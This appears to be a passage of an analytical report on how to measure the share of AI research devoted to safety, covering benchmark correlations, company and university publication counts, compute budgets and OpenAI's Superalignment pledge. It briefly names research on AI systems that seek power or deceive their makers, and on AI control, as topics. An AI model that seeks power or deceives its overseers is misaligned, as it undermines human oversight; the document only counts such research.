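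They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put every benchmark on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its value on that combination. This one score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' benchmark scores.

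Next they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation they used is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order in both rankings except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

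| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts (used in oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Holding a conversation that people would rate highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 0.33 |
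| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore track general ability at least as well as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may not hold for current ones.

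This result doesn't justify cutting the safety share in half. Half of the benchmarks doesn't mean half of the papers, and some subjects, including interpretability, had too few established benchmarks for the study to cover. A correlation across different models also doesn't show what a particular method does to one model. For example, the Brier score, which grades how well a model's stated confidence matches the outcomes, has a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy across language models. But a researcher comparing two techniques on the same model can still validly use it to see which gives more reliable estimates of confidence.

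The study does undermine trust in the "safety" label. Ren and colleagues describe how people treat work by safety teams as safety research by default, how companies gain good publicity from the word, and how researchers use it to appeal to grant-makers. A language model that reads only titles and abstracts will mostly classify papers as their authors describe them. Some of the rise since 2019 could therefore come from researchers describing familiar work in newly popular terms. To estimate how much, an analyst could check a random sample of safety papers to see whether each method improved safety on a fixed model by more than it improved general ability.

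A good reply is that useful safety work may legitimately raise capability. Fixing a model that misreads its instructions makes it both safer and less annoying to use. Some alignment researchers distinguish what a system can do from how readily people can direct it towards a chosen goal, and argue that alignment concerns only the second. Supporters of scalable oversight, which develops ways to supervise models on tasks too hard for people to check, argue that nobody will be able to oversee superhuman systems without it. If they are right, this work is necessary no matter how much it also improves a model's test scores.

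Ren and colleagues answer that current benchmarks don't isolate these benefits, and that researchers should favour problems that bigger models won't solve anyway. It seems right that work that improves both safety and capability can be real safety research. But it is weak evidence that a company cares about safety, because a company that cared only about selling a better model would also pay for it, so safety work that doesn't improve capability is stronger evidence.

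### Moving one contested class

Alignment training, which includes training on human feedback, is the obvious category to move out of safety. Any paper moved out of safety is counted as a capabilities paper, so the total stays at 55,794.

| Rule | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Count half of alignment training | 2,099.5 | 3.8% |
| Move all alignment training to capabilities | 1,871 | 3.4% |
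| Move scalable oversight (164 papers) as well | 1,707 | 3.1% |

Moving alignment training out of the safety class removes a fifth of the safety papers. Broadening the definition of safety could change the count far more. If the class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability held 3,000 papers (an invented figure), adding it to safety would raise the share to 9.5 per cent.

The effect of excluding alignment training on the trend depends on when the contested papers appeared. If they had always made up the same fraction of safety research, removing them would lower every year's share but leave the 25-fold rise unchanged. If they instead made up none of the nine safety papers in 2019 and a quarter of the 999 in 2026, removing them would reduce the 2026 share to 6.3 per cent and the rise to about 19-fold.

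## Comparing the dominant companies with universities

The largest AI companies devote more of their published papers to safety than leading universities do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 16 per cent for five companies and 12 per cent for six universities. This is weak evidence against the idea that dominant companies neglect safety, because companies decide which of their research to publish, and a mild preference for publishing safety work could account for the whole difference.

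### How the comparison works

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers found most of them by searching the OpenAlex database for terms such as "language model". OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so they added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They didn't do this for Meta, whose count is probably too low.

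A keyword search and a language model then picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a broad class that includes bias, privacy and policy.

Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit among them. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. Some credit also goes to authors outside the eleven institutions, which shrinks the sample by about two-fifths.

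| Papers, with credit divided by authorship | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 255 | 438 |
| Other generative AI | 1,272 | 3,140 |
| Total | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety share | 16.7% | 12.2% |

In the published table, the row labelled "All Generative AI" leaves out the safety papers. Dividing 255 by 1,272 therefore gives a safety share of 20 per cent, which is too high.

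Google DeepMind published 969 of the 1,527 company papers and Microsoft published 369, so the company figure mostly reflects those two. OpenAI and Anthropic together published 126, or 8 per cent, although they used nearly half the computing power of the five leading developers at the end of 2025. Those 126 papers could still account for the whole gap between companies and universities. If two-thirds of them were about safety, the other three companies' share would be about 12 per cent, the same as the universities'.

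The sample also has no small AI companies. Universities differ from Google in many ways besides size, such as having no product to sell, so a gap between the two groups can't be attributed to concentration.

### Who gets cited

Companies have a much clearer lead in citations. Their papers received 119,845, compared with 78,858 for the universities, although the universities published more than twice as many papers. Company papers average 78 citations and university papers average 22. Google DeepMind has more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities.

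Even after allowing for the papers' subjects, Strauss and colleagues found that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1 per cent. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) reviews earlier studies that found the same pattern for AI papers in general, not only those on safety.

Citation totals depend heavily on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues think their data omit one OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise the companies' combined total by 11 per cent and OpenAI's total by 73 per cent. Citations are reasonable evidence that a few companies influence which safety problems other researchers take up, but they don't show how a company divides its budget.

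### Which subjects each group studies

Companies' safety papers are mostly about alignment and testing models, usually before release. Universities produce most of the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight high-risk uses and problems, and found them in only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. The percentages in brackets below are shares of each group's total.

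| Area | Company papers | University papers | Matching papers that concern safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) | 26% |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) | 38% |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) | 18% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) | 55% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) | 85% |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) | 38% |
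| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) | 94% |

The universities' lead comes almost entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. In proportion to their total output, companies publish twice as much on accuracy as universities do. The two groups are about level in the other four areas.

The 4 and 6 per cent figures are rough estimates. The search words for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", which might miss a paper about diagnosing patients. The figures also include papers that don't concern safety. Only 18 per cent of the finance papers do, and the rest presumably just apply models to finance. Applying the percentages in the last column to both groups combined suggests that safety papers on these subjects make up roughly 2 per cent of all the papers.

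The distinction between research before and after release is also unclear. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to review the papers on testing, and the models classified only 15 to 35 per cent as dealing substantively with released products. The share was about the same for companies and universities.

### Profit or fear of catastrophe

Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. First, companies have commercial reasons not to fill them. A company that published a study of how its chatbot misleads patients might lose customers, attract regulators and give evidence to people suing it. Second, companies control the records of what users ask and what goes wrong, so university researchers can't easily do the work in their place.

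The other explanation is concern with existential risk, the possibility of AI causing human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. Strauss and colleagues argue that alignment and testing research grew out of a philosophy in which the model itself is the danger. In their view, this has drawn companies, and later universities, towards speculative future threats and away from the harm products do now.

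Universities have no chatbot to protect, yet only 6 per cent of their papers address these subjects, which weakens the commercial explanation. Strauss and colleagues can reply that universities lack the data. That is plausible for studies of addiction, which require following real users, but less convincing for copyright or auditing.

The commercial explanation fits better if it is narrowed to the claim that companies neglect externalities. Customers notice when a model invents facts, so a company earns something by fixing the problem. Much of the harm from misinformation falls on people who never used the product, and companies do much less research on it than universities do, as we would expect if the narrower claim were true. However, eight papers on misinformation are weak evidence.

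There is more evidence against the existential-risk explanation. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that private AI research leaned towards advertising, recommendation systems and hardware, while medical, legal and ethical subjects were more common in public research. Companies were therefore already leaving those subjects to universities before the chatbot boom, and fear of extinction can't explain their leaning towards advertising.

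If that fear shaped company research, papers on AI systems that seek power or deceive their makers should be common, but a 2024 survey found few. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Improving human feedback was the most common topic, at 39 per cent of papers, followed by interpretability at 24 per cent, robustness at 13 per cent and safety evaluations at 11 per cent. Three papers (4 per cent) were about power-seeking, one used model organisms, and none dealt with control or with the risks of several AI systems interacting.

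Delaney and colleagues considered how research on each subject could improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations and make its models more useful. Research on human feedback does all three. Work on power-seeking could make models less useful, since a model that avoids gaining resources or pursuing goals persistently may be worse at managing a supply chain. Interpretability research is harder to explain this way, because customers hardly see the benefit. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may be the reason.

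Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, gives a similar account in *Reflections on OpenAI*. He saw more safety work on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and political manipulation, than on theoretical ones such as power-seeking, and wrote that most of the safety work goes unpublished. If that is typical, the companies neglect current harms less than their papers suggest. However, this is one person's impression of one company, based on just over a year there, during which it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people (Willison, 2025).

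Strauss and colleagues describe catastrophic risks as improbable, while Anthropic, in *Core Views on AI Safety*, treats them as plausible enough to plan around. Counting papers cannot settle this disagreement about values. Someone who accepts Anthropic's view has good reason to prioritize research done before release, because monitoring a product in use may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

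### How far to trust the map of company research

The numbers in Delaney and colleagues' map are less reliable than the percentages make them seem. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a web summary of the first version, reports a count of 61 papers. The count rose to 80 after the researchers fixed an error in their code.

The corrected version still has gaps. In the comments on Stein-Perlman (2024, *IAPS*), Arthur Conmy of DeepMind's interpretability team estimated that the data missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability work. Delaney replied that the missing papers had neither the right words in their titles nor a link on the company's website, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. That is a fair reason to leave them out, but differences between companies therefore partly reflect how each one runs its website.

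The map is also becoming outdated. Anthropic has since published work on model organisms, so a count today would probably include more than one such paper.

Research on human feedback also makes models more useful, so how it is classified affects the comparison with universities. If it made up the same 39 per cent of the companies' safety papers in Strauss and colleagues' sample, counting those papers as capabilities research would cut the companies' safety share to about 10 per cent. The universities' share would also fall, but by an unknown amount, so it is unclear whether the companies would keep their lead.

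### Counting company websites and conference papers

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, compared 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 onwards, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 and 233 DeepMind papers from 2023, all listed on the companies' own websites. Finke used a language model to classify each item by its title as safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mainly from around 2023.

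Readers of the LessWrong version of Finke's post pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program didn't search. One reader named 15 missing items and said there were many others. If 40 of the 86 Anthropic posts were about safety (47 per cent), adding 15 more safety posts would raise the share to 54 per cent. If most of those 15 were recent, the decline could disappear. Finke agreed that a second version should include the missing items.

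DeepMind, by contrast, publishes a lot of AI research on scientific subjects, which contains few secrets that rivals could use. This makes its safety share look small beside those of companies that do little science. Finke also warns that a paper on an index differs from a post on a company's front page. The count is a useful guide to what each company wants the public to see, but it can't be used to rank them by their commitment to safety.

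The 2026 LessWrong count uses a more uniform unit, the conference paper. Among about 2,300 safety papers whose text the researchers could retrieve, Google DeepMind appears on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, that is at most 232 papers, about a tenth of the total. Most safety papers at the leading conferences therefore come from outside the three companies, although the researchers think they missed around 10 per cent of affiliations.

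Having an author on a paper is also weaker evidence of a company's contribution than leading the work. DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers. Yamauchi and Katsurai found a similar pattern in 20,549 papers at two other AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. Academics led most of the 1,919 papers that companies and universities wrote together. None of these figures gives the share of a company's papers that are about safety, because the conference researchers didn't count the companies' capabilities papers. Searching all the accepted papers for the same affiliations would provide the missing count.

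### What the companies don't publish

The comparison with universities depends on companies publishing safety and capabilities research equally readily, and Anthropic has said that it doesn't. It generally keeps capabilities research private because it doesn't want to speed up capabilities progress. OpenAI predicted in 2018 that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, while sharing safety research would become more important. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or dataset sizes of several of their largest systems.

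DeepMind has become more secretive too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The newspaper's evidence came from seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, 2025, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. But its co-founder Demis Hassabis told Albergotti (2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*) that commercial pressure means companies can't share some things as openly as before.

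Companies also hold back safety research. DeepMind's new rules made it harder to publish work that exposes weaknesses in products. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on defending a model could help attackers, and that safety methods that also improve a model are valuable to competitors. Even so, companies probably publish safety work more readily than capabilities work, but nobody has measured by how much.

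### Correcting for selective publication

An analyst can still work out what different amounts of selective publication would imply. Suppose a company completes *S* safety projects and *C* capabilities projects. If it publishes a fraction *p* of the safety projects and *q* of the capabilities projects, outsiders see *pS* safety papers and *qC* capabilities papers.

The correction is simplest in odds, which here means the number of safety projects for each capabilities project. The true odds are *S*/*C*, and the observed odds are

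*pS* / *qC* = (*p*/*q*) × (*S*/*C*)

If *r* stands for *p*/*q*, the ratio of the two publication rates, then

true odds = observed odds / *r*

An observed share of 16 per cent means odds of 16/84, or 0.190. If companies publish safety work three times as readily as other work, the true odds are 0.190/3, or 0.063. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds gives a true share of 0.063/1.063, or about 6 per cent.

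For example, a company that finishes 60 safety projects and 940 capabilities projects has a true safety share of 6 per cent. If it publishes 60 per cent of the safety projects and 20 per cent of the capabilities projects, it produces 36 safety papers and 188 capabilities papers, so anyone counting the papers would find a safety share of about 16 per cent.

The table applies the correction to the companies in Strauss and colleagues' sample, and to an imaginary company with a much higher observed share.

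| Ratio of publication rates (*r*) | True share if 16% is observed | True share if 60% is observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (safety work published half as readily) | 28% | 75% |
| 1 (no difference) | 16% | 60% |
| 1.4 | 12% | 52% |
| 2 | 9% | 43% |
| 3 | 6% | 33% |
| 5 | 4% | 23% |
| 10 | 2% | 13% |

If companies are just 1.4 times as likely to publish a safety project as a capabilities project (70 per cent against 50 per cent, for example), and universities publish both kinds equally readily, then safety makes up the same share of research at both, 12 per cent. Given Anthropic's stated policy, a ratio of 1.4 doesn't seem high, so the companies' lead over universities is weak evidence that they do proportionally more safety research.

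A common mistake is to divide the share itself by *r*. With a ratio of 3, a share of 16 per cent becomes 5.3 per cent, which is close enough, but a share of 60 per cent becomes 20 per cent when the right answer is 33. The shortcut would therefore badly understate the safety share of a company that publishes mostly safety research.

The effect of secrecy on the combined safety share also depends on which company is secretive. Suppose one company publishes 50 safety papers and 50 on capabilities, and another publishes 50 on safety and 850 on capabilities. Their combined safety share is 10 per cent. If only the first company hides nine-tenths of its capabilities research, it has 500 capabilities projects, and the true combined share is 6.9 per cent. If only the second does, it has 8,500, and the true share is 1.2 per cent. Google DeepMind and Microsoft publish most of the company papers in the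 sample, so their publication habits could affect the result much more than Anthropic's.

Growing secrecy can especially mislead studies of concentration. If companies that pull ahead also start publishing less of their capabilities research, safety's share of published research will rise along with concentration, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that concentration is good for safety.

The best way to measure *r* would be to take a company's list of finished projects and check which ones became papers. Outsiders rarely see such a list, but they could make a rough estimate by comparing safety's share of researchers with its share of papers. If 5 per cent of a company's researchers worked on safety and 16 per cent of its papers were about safety, the implied ratio would be 0.190/0.053, or about 3.6. This estimate assumes that safety researchers finish as many projects per person as their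 colleagues do.

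## Counting budgets, staff and computing power

A company's managers divide money, people and chips between safety and capabilities before anyone writes a paper. Counting these inputs reflects the decision that concentration might affect more directly than counting papers does, and it avoids the problem of companies publishing some kinds of work more readily than others. It also accounts for the size of each project, whereas in a count of publications, a paper that took two people a month carries the same weight as one that took thirty people a year.

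Budgets, staff and computing power are a better guide than results to what a company has chosen to do, but they don't measure progress. A company that wastes half its safety budget can have the same safety share as one that spends every dollar well.

Outsiders rarely see companies' safety budgets. American accounting rules require public companies to report their total research expense but not how much of it went to safety, and a detailed breakdown could help competitors. Some companies may not know how much they spend on safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's registration statement as describing the company's computing power as a single pool, which it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A company that manages its chips this way has to make a special effort to find out how many are used for safety.

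### Computing power

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan adds that the figure depends on best-effort labels.

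Measuring the safety share over a single week can be misleading because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a company normally uses 100,000 chips for research, 6,000 of them for safety. If a training run on 50,000 of the other chips ends and those chips stand idle for a week, the safety share of chips in use rises from 6 to 12 per cent, although the safety team still uses 6,000.

The 6 per cent is also a share of research computing, which is only part of total computing. Gan reports from the registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing expense in the first half of 2026. The rest covered research, model development, internal use and free users. If research took half to three-quarters of the total, safety took 3 to 4.5 per cent of the total.

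Outside estimates help measure total research spending, but not the part that goes to safety. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that about three-quarters of OpenAI's computing expense in 2024 went to research, but doesn't break that research down further. Gan points out that the cloud companies renting out the chips can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but have a harder time telling safety research from capabilities research.

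### Money

Anthropic's percentage allows a rough estimate in dollars. If research took between half and three-quarters of the $8.945 billion computing expense for the first half of 2026, and 6 per cent of research computing went to safety, the company spent about $270 million to $400 million on computing for safety research in those six months. This assumes that one week in July was typical of the preceding six months, which is a strong assumption. The estimate also excludes researchers' pay.

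OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research in 2025, according to leaked figures, but the share that went to safety is unknown. Each percentage point is worth about $192 million, so a safety share of 6 per cent would mean nearly $1 billion a year more than a share of 1 per cent.

### Staff

Staff numbers should be the easiest input to count from outside because researchers put their names on papers, but job titles don't show what people work on. A team's size can also be a poor guide to the size of a company's safety effort.

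OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, had about 25 members when the company disbanded it in May 2024. OpenAI employed roughly 1,000 people around that time, by French-Owen's account, so the team made up about 2.5 per cent of the staff. Including the other OpenAI teams that worked on the safety of existing products would raise the safety share, and so would counting only researchers, since the 1,000 employees included people who did no research.

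Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* suggests weighting each publication by its number of authors or by another estimate of effort. This would improve on counting papers, but it would still miss people whose work the company keeps private. Headcounts are also becoming a weaker measure of research effort as AI systems do more of the work. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of its research computing in the same July week, and a headcount would not include the agents that did that research.

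Finke recommends the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as a much better comparison of companies. A panel of outside experts grades each company's safety practices. A company could earn a good grade by publishing a thorough policy that cost very little, while one that spends heavily on research but explains none of it could earn a poor grade. The grades are useful for checking whether a company that reports a large safety budget has anything to show for it, but they can't be converted into the share of spending devoted to safety.

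### One company with three safety shares

The imaginary company from the beginning assigned 20 of its 200 researchers and 600 of its 20,000 chips to oversight. Suppose each researcher costs $1 million a year and each chip costs $20,000 a year to own and run.

| Input | Safety | All research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 people | 200 people | 10% |
| Computing power | 600 chips | 20,000 chips | 3% |
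| Money | $32 million | $600 million | 5.3% |

The money for safety consists of $20 million in pay and $12 million for chips. When safety researchers earn the same as their colleagues and use chips of the same price, the share by money is a weighted average of the other two:

money share = *w* × staff share + (1 − *w*) × computing share

where *w* is the fraction of the research budget that goes on pay. Here *w* is one-third, so the money share is 10/3 + (2 × 3)/3, or 5.3 per cent. The more a company spends on chips, the closer its money share gets to its computing share.

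Prices can therefore change the money share even when managers change nothing. If chips become 30 per cent more expensive, the company spends $35.6 million on safety out of $720 million, and the share falls to 4.9 per cent. An analyst who saw only the budget might report that the company had lost interest in safety, although it had spent $3.6 million more on the same safety staff and chips.

### What OpenAI promised in 2023

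OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for AI safety in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to making AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. Because the pledge covered only compute OpenAI had already secured and spread its use over four years, it was considerably weaker than a promise of a fifth of the company's computing power, as it is often described.

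OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so later purchases didn't increase the amount promised. The computing power was for work on the problem, not specifically for the new team, because OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI said it would provide the computing power "over the next four years" but didn't specify how much it would provide each year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

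These readings lead to very different amounts. Suppose a company has secured 10,000 chips when it makes the promise, and the number it uses triples each year after the first. (The researcher You estimates that OpenAI's computing expense grows about threefold a year.) Over four years the company uses 400,000 chip-years, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading of the promise | Safety chips in the first year | Safety chip-years over four years | Share of all chip-years |
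|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 2,000 | 80,000 | 20% |
| 20% of the original chips every year | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2% |
| 5% of the original chips every year | 500 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% of the original chips for three years, then 17% | 100 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

Most people would probably take "a fifth of a company's computing power" to mean the amount in the top row, which is forty times the amount in either of the bottom two rows.

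### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got much less through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

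This is good evidence that the team was short of chips. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because a company that planned to provide 5 per cent a year, or most of the total in the fourth year, would also have been far below 20 per cent after ten months. Work by other teams might also have counted towards the 20 per cent. However, the promise was not much of a constraint, because nobody can show that it was broken even after ten months of refused requests.

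Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the problems had existed from the start. Kahn's sources also described Sutskever as the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments about chips. If they are right, the resources for one of the world's most prominent safety projects depended partly on one person's standing with a few colleagues. The same could happen in any company, but it matters more to the field when only a few companies have enough chips for such a project.

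### After the team ended

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

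There is a case for placing safety researchers in the wider research group. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, contrasts this with keeping them cloistered, but also finds good reason to be sceptical that safety would get enough priority. Researchers who work beside the people training a model may find it easier to change how that model learns. But their work is much harder to count, because somebody who spends two days a week on safety inside a training team doesn't appear in the headcount or chip budget of a separate safety team.

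Later commitments have mostly concerned procedures. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models, have internal teams check the controls and let independent auditors assess them. Gan notes that the accord sets no amount of computing power for safety research. An auditor could find that a company had kept every promise without learning its safety share.

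### Writing a promise that outsiders can check

OpenAI's pledge included a percentage but omitted most of the details an auditor would need. The right-hand column below shows one way to supply them.

| | OpenAI's pledge | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Computing power secured by July 2023 | All computing used for research in the period |
| Period | Over four years | Every quarter, with no postponing to later quarters |
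| Definition | Work on superintelligence alignment | A published list of qualifying work and a rule for mixed projects |
| Auditor | None named | An outside evaluator with access to the usage records |

A company can promise its safety team a fixed stock of chips or a percentage of its current research computing. A fixed stock gives the team certainty, but the team's share of computing shrinks as the company grows. A percentage grows with the company's research, but the team could lose chips if the company cuts research to serve more customers. The company could also promise whichever amount is larger.

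Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the records an auditor would use. Each company would keep a database of all its computing, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for an hour). Each entry would list the type of work, the hours used, and details such as the user, chip type and model. Dean and Larsen warn that the basic method wouldn't be reliable enough if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

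If that means 6 per cent of all computing, the possible error is larger than Anthropic's whole safety effort, which probably took between 3 and 4.5 per cent. Dean and Larsen designed their method to verify a slowdown in AI development. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of computing, a change large enough for an auditor to detect despite the error. Verifying that a company had raised safety's share from 4 to 6 per cent would be much harder.

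The definition of "capabilities activities" has to hold up even if companies redescribe their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather label harmless work as capabilities than miss real capabilities work. They also treat work that uses little computing power as negligible. Both choices make sense for slowing AI development, but an analyst who used the definition to calculate a safety share would probably get a figure that is too low and would learn almost nothing about theoretical research.

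Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, and that they will monitor measurements such as how it allocates computing power. If the evaluators regularly publish the share that goes to safety, using a fixed definition, those figures will be far more useful than the one for a single week in July.

### A third of the research budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the paper in 2024. The proposal covers work including oversight, robustness, interpretability, reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities and defending society against misuse.

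Bengio and colleagues argue that these problems are unlikely to disappear as models become more capable, and that training bigger models won't solve them. Many of the problems had received little research, so the researchers think more work may bring progress, but they don't know whether technical work can solve them in time. They also argue that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. A company without reliable safety methods must either release systems it can't trust or fall behind a rival that is willing to release them.

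Safety made up only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications, though its share at leading conferences has since risen well above that. Anthropic devotes 6 per cent of its research computing to safety. It would need to multiply that amount by more than five to reach a third of the same total.

The case for doing much more safety work doesn't establish an exact fraction. Bengio and colleagues call a third comparable to the funding for capabilities, which is a judgement about priorities and not an estimate of where extra safety spending stops being worthwhile. A company that spent a third on safety and the rest on capabilities would still spend twice as much on capabilities.

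A company could easily meet the target by relabelling existing work. Suppose it spends $60 million of its $900 million research budget on safety, then reclassifies $140 million of training on human feedback and $100 million of product reliability testing as safety. Its safety budget is now $300 million, a third of the total, but no researcher has changed projects. The proposal's broad definition makes this easier because both kinds of work could plausibly qualify. An auditor could reduce the problem by also applying the new definition to the previous year's budget, which would show a third in both years and no increase.

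Some safety work needs less computing power, which also makes a spending target hard to meet. For the imaginary company with 200 researchers, a third of the budget is $200 million. If safety kept its 600 chips, which cost $12 million, the company would have to spend the other $188 million on pay, enough to put 188 of its 200 researchers on safety. If safety kept its 20 researchers instead, the company would have to give them 9,000 chips, or 450 each, while the other 180 researchers would have about 61 each. Neither plan sounds sensible. It would be more natural to give safety a third of the people and a third of the chips, but only if the company had enough good projects that needed the chips.

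AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) notes that some safety research needs large amounts of computing, to run experiments or to monitor models in use. It suggests that governments could require companies to spend a set percentage of their computing on safety research, preferably done in the open. One of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team had ambitious ideas that it couldn't pursue for lack of chips. Low use of computing by safety teams is therefore poor evidence that they need little, because managers may have refused them more.

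Extra computing could still bring diminishing returns. In Gan's model, a company starts with 5 per cent of its computing in safety research and 50 per cent in capabilities research. Half of what it learns about safety needs no dedicated computing, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Raising safety to a third of research computing means raising it from 5 to 18.3 per cent of all computing. The rate of learning is then

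½ + ½ × √(18.3/5) ≈ 1.46

times the original rate. Nearly four times the computing speeds up safety research by 46 per cent. Capabilities research falls to 36.7 per cent of computing, and because its pace also follows a square root in the model, it slows by about 14 per cent (√(36.7/50) ≈ 0.86). These responses are Gan's assumptions, and a safety project that can't begin without 5,000 chips wouldn't follow a smooth curve at all. If they are roughly right, a third of the computing buys much less than a proportional increase in safety knowledge, but it also gives safety researchers more time before stronger models arrive.

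## Judging what one large outside funder does to safety research

Much of the grant money for outside safety researchers comes from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It began supporting AI safety in 2015, according to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give mainly through the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient's staff investigate and recommend the grants.

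A dominant funder could enlarge the field by paying for work that no company would buy. It could at the same time narrow the range of research, because so many researchers' incomes would depend on what a few people believe.

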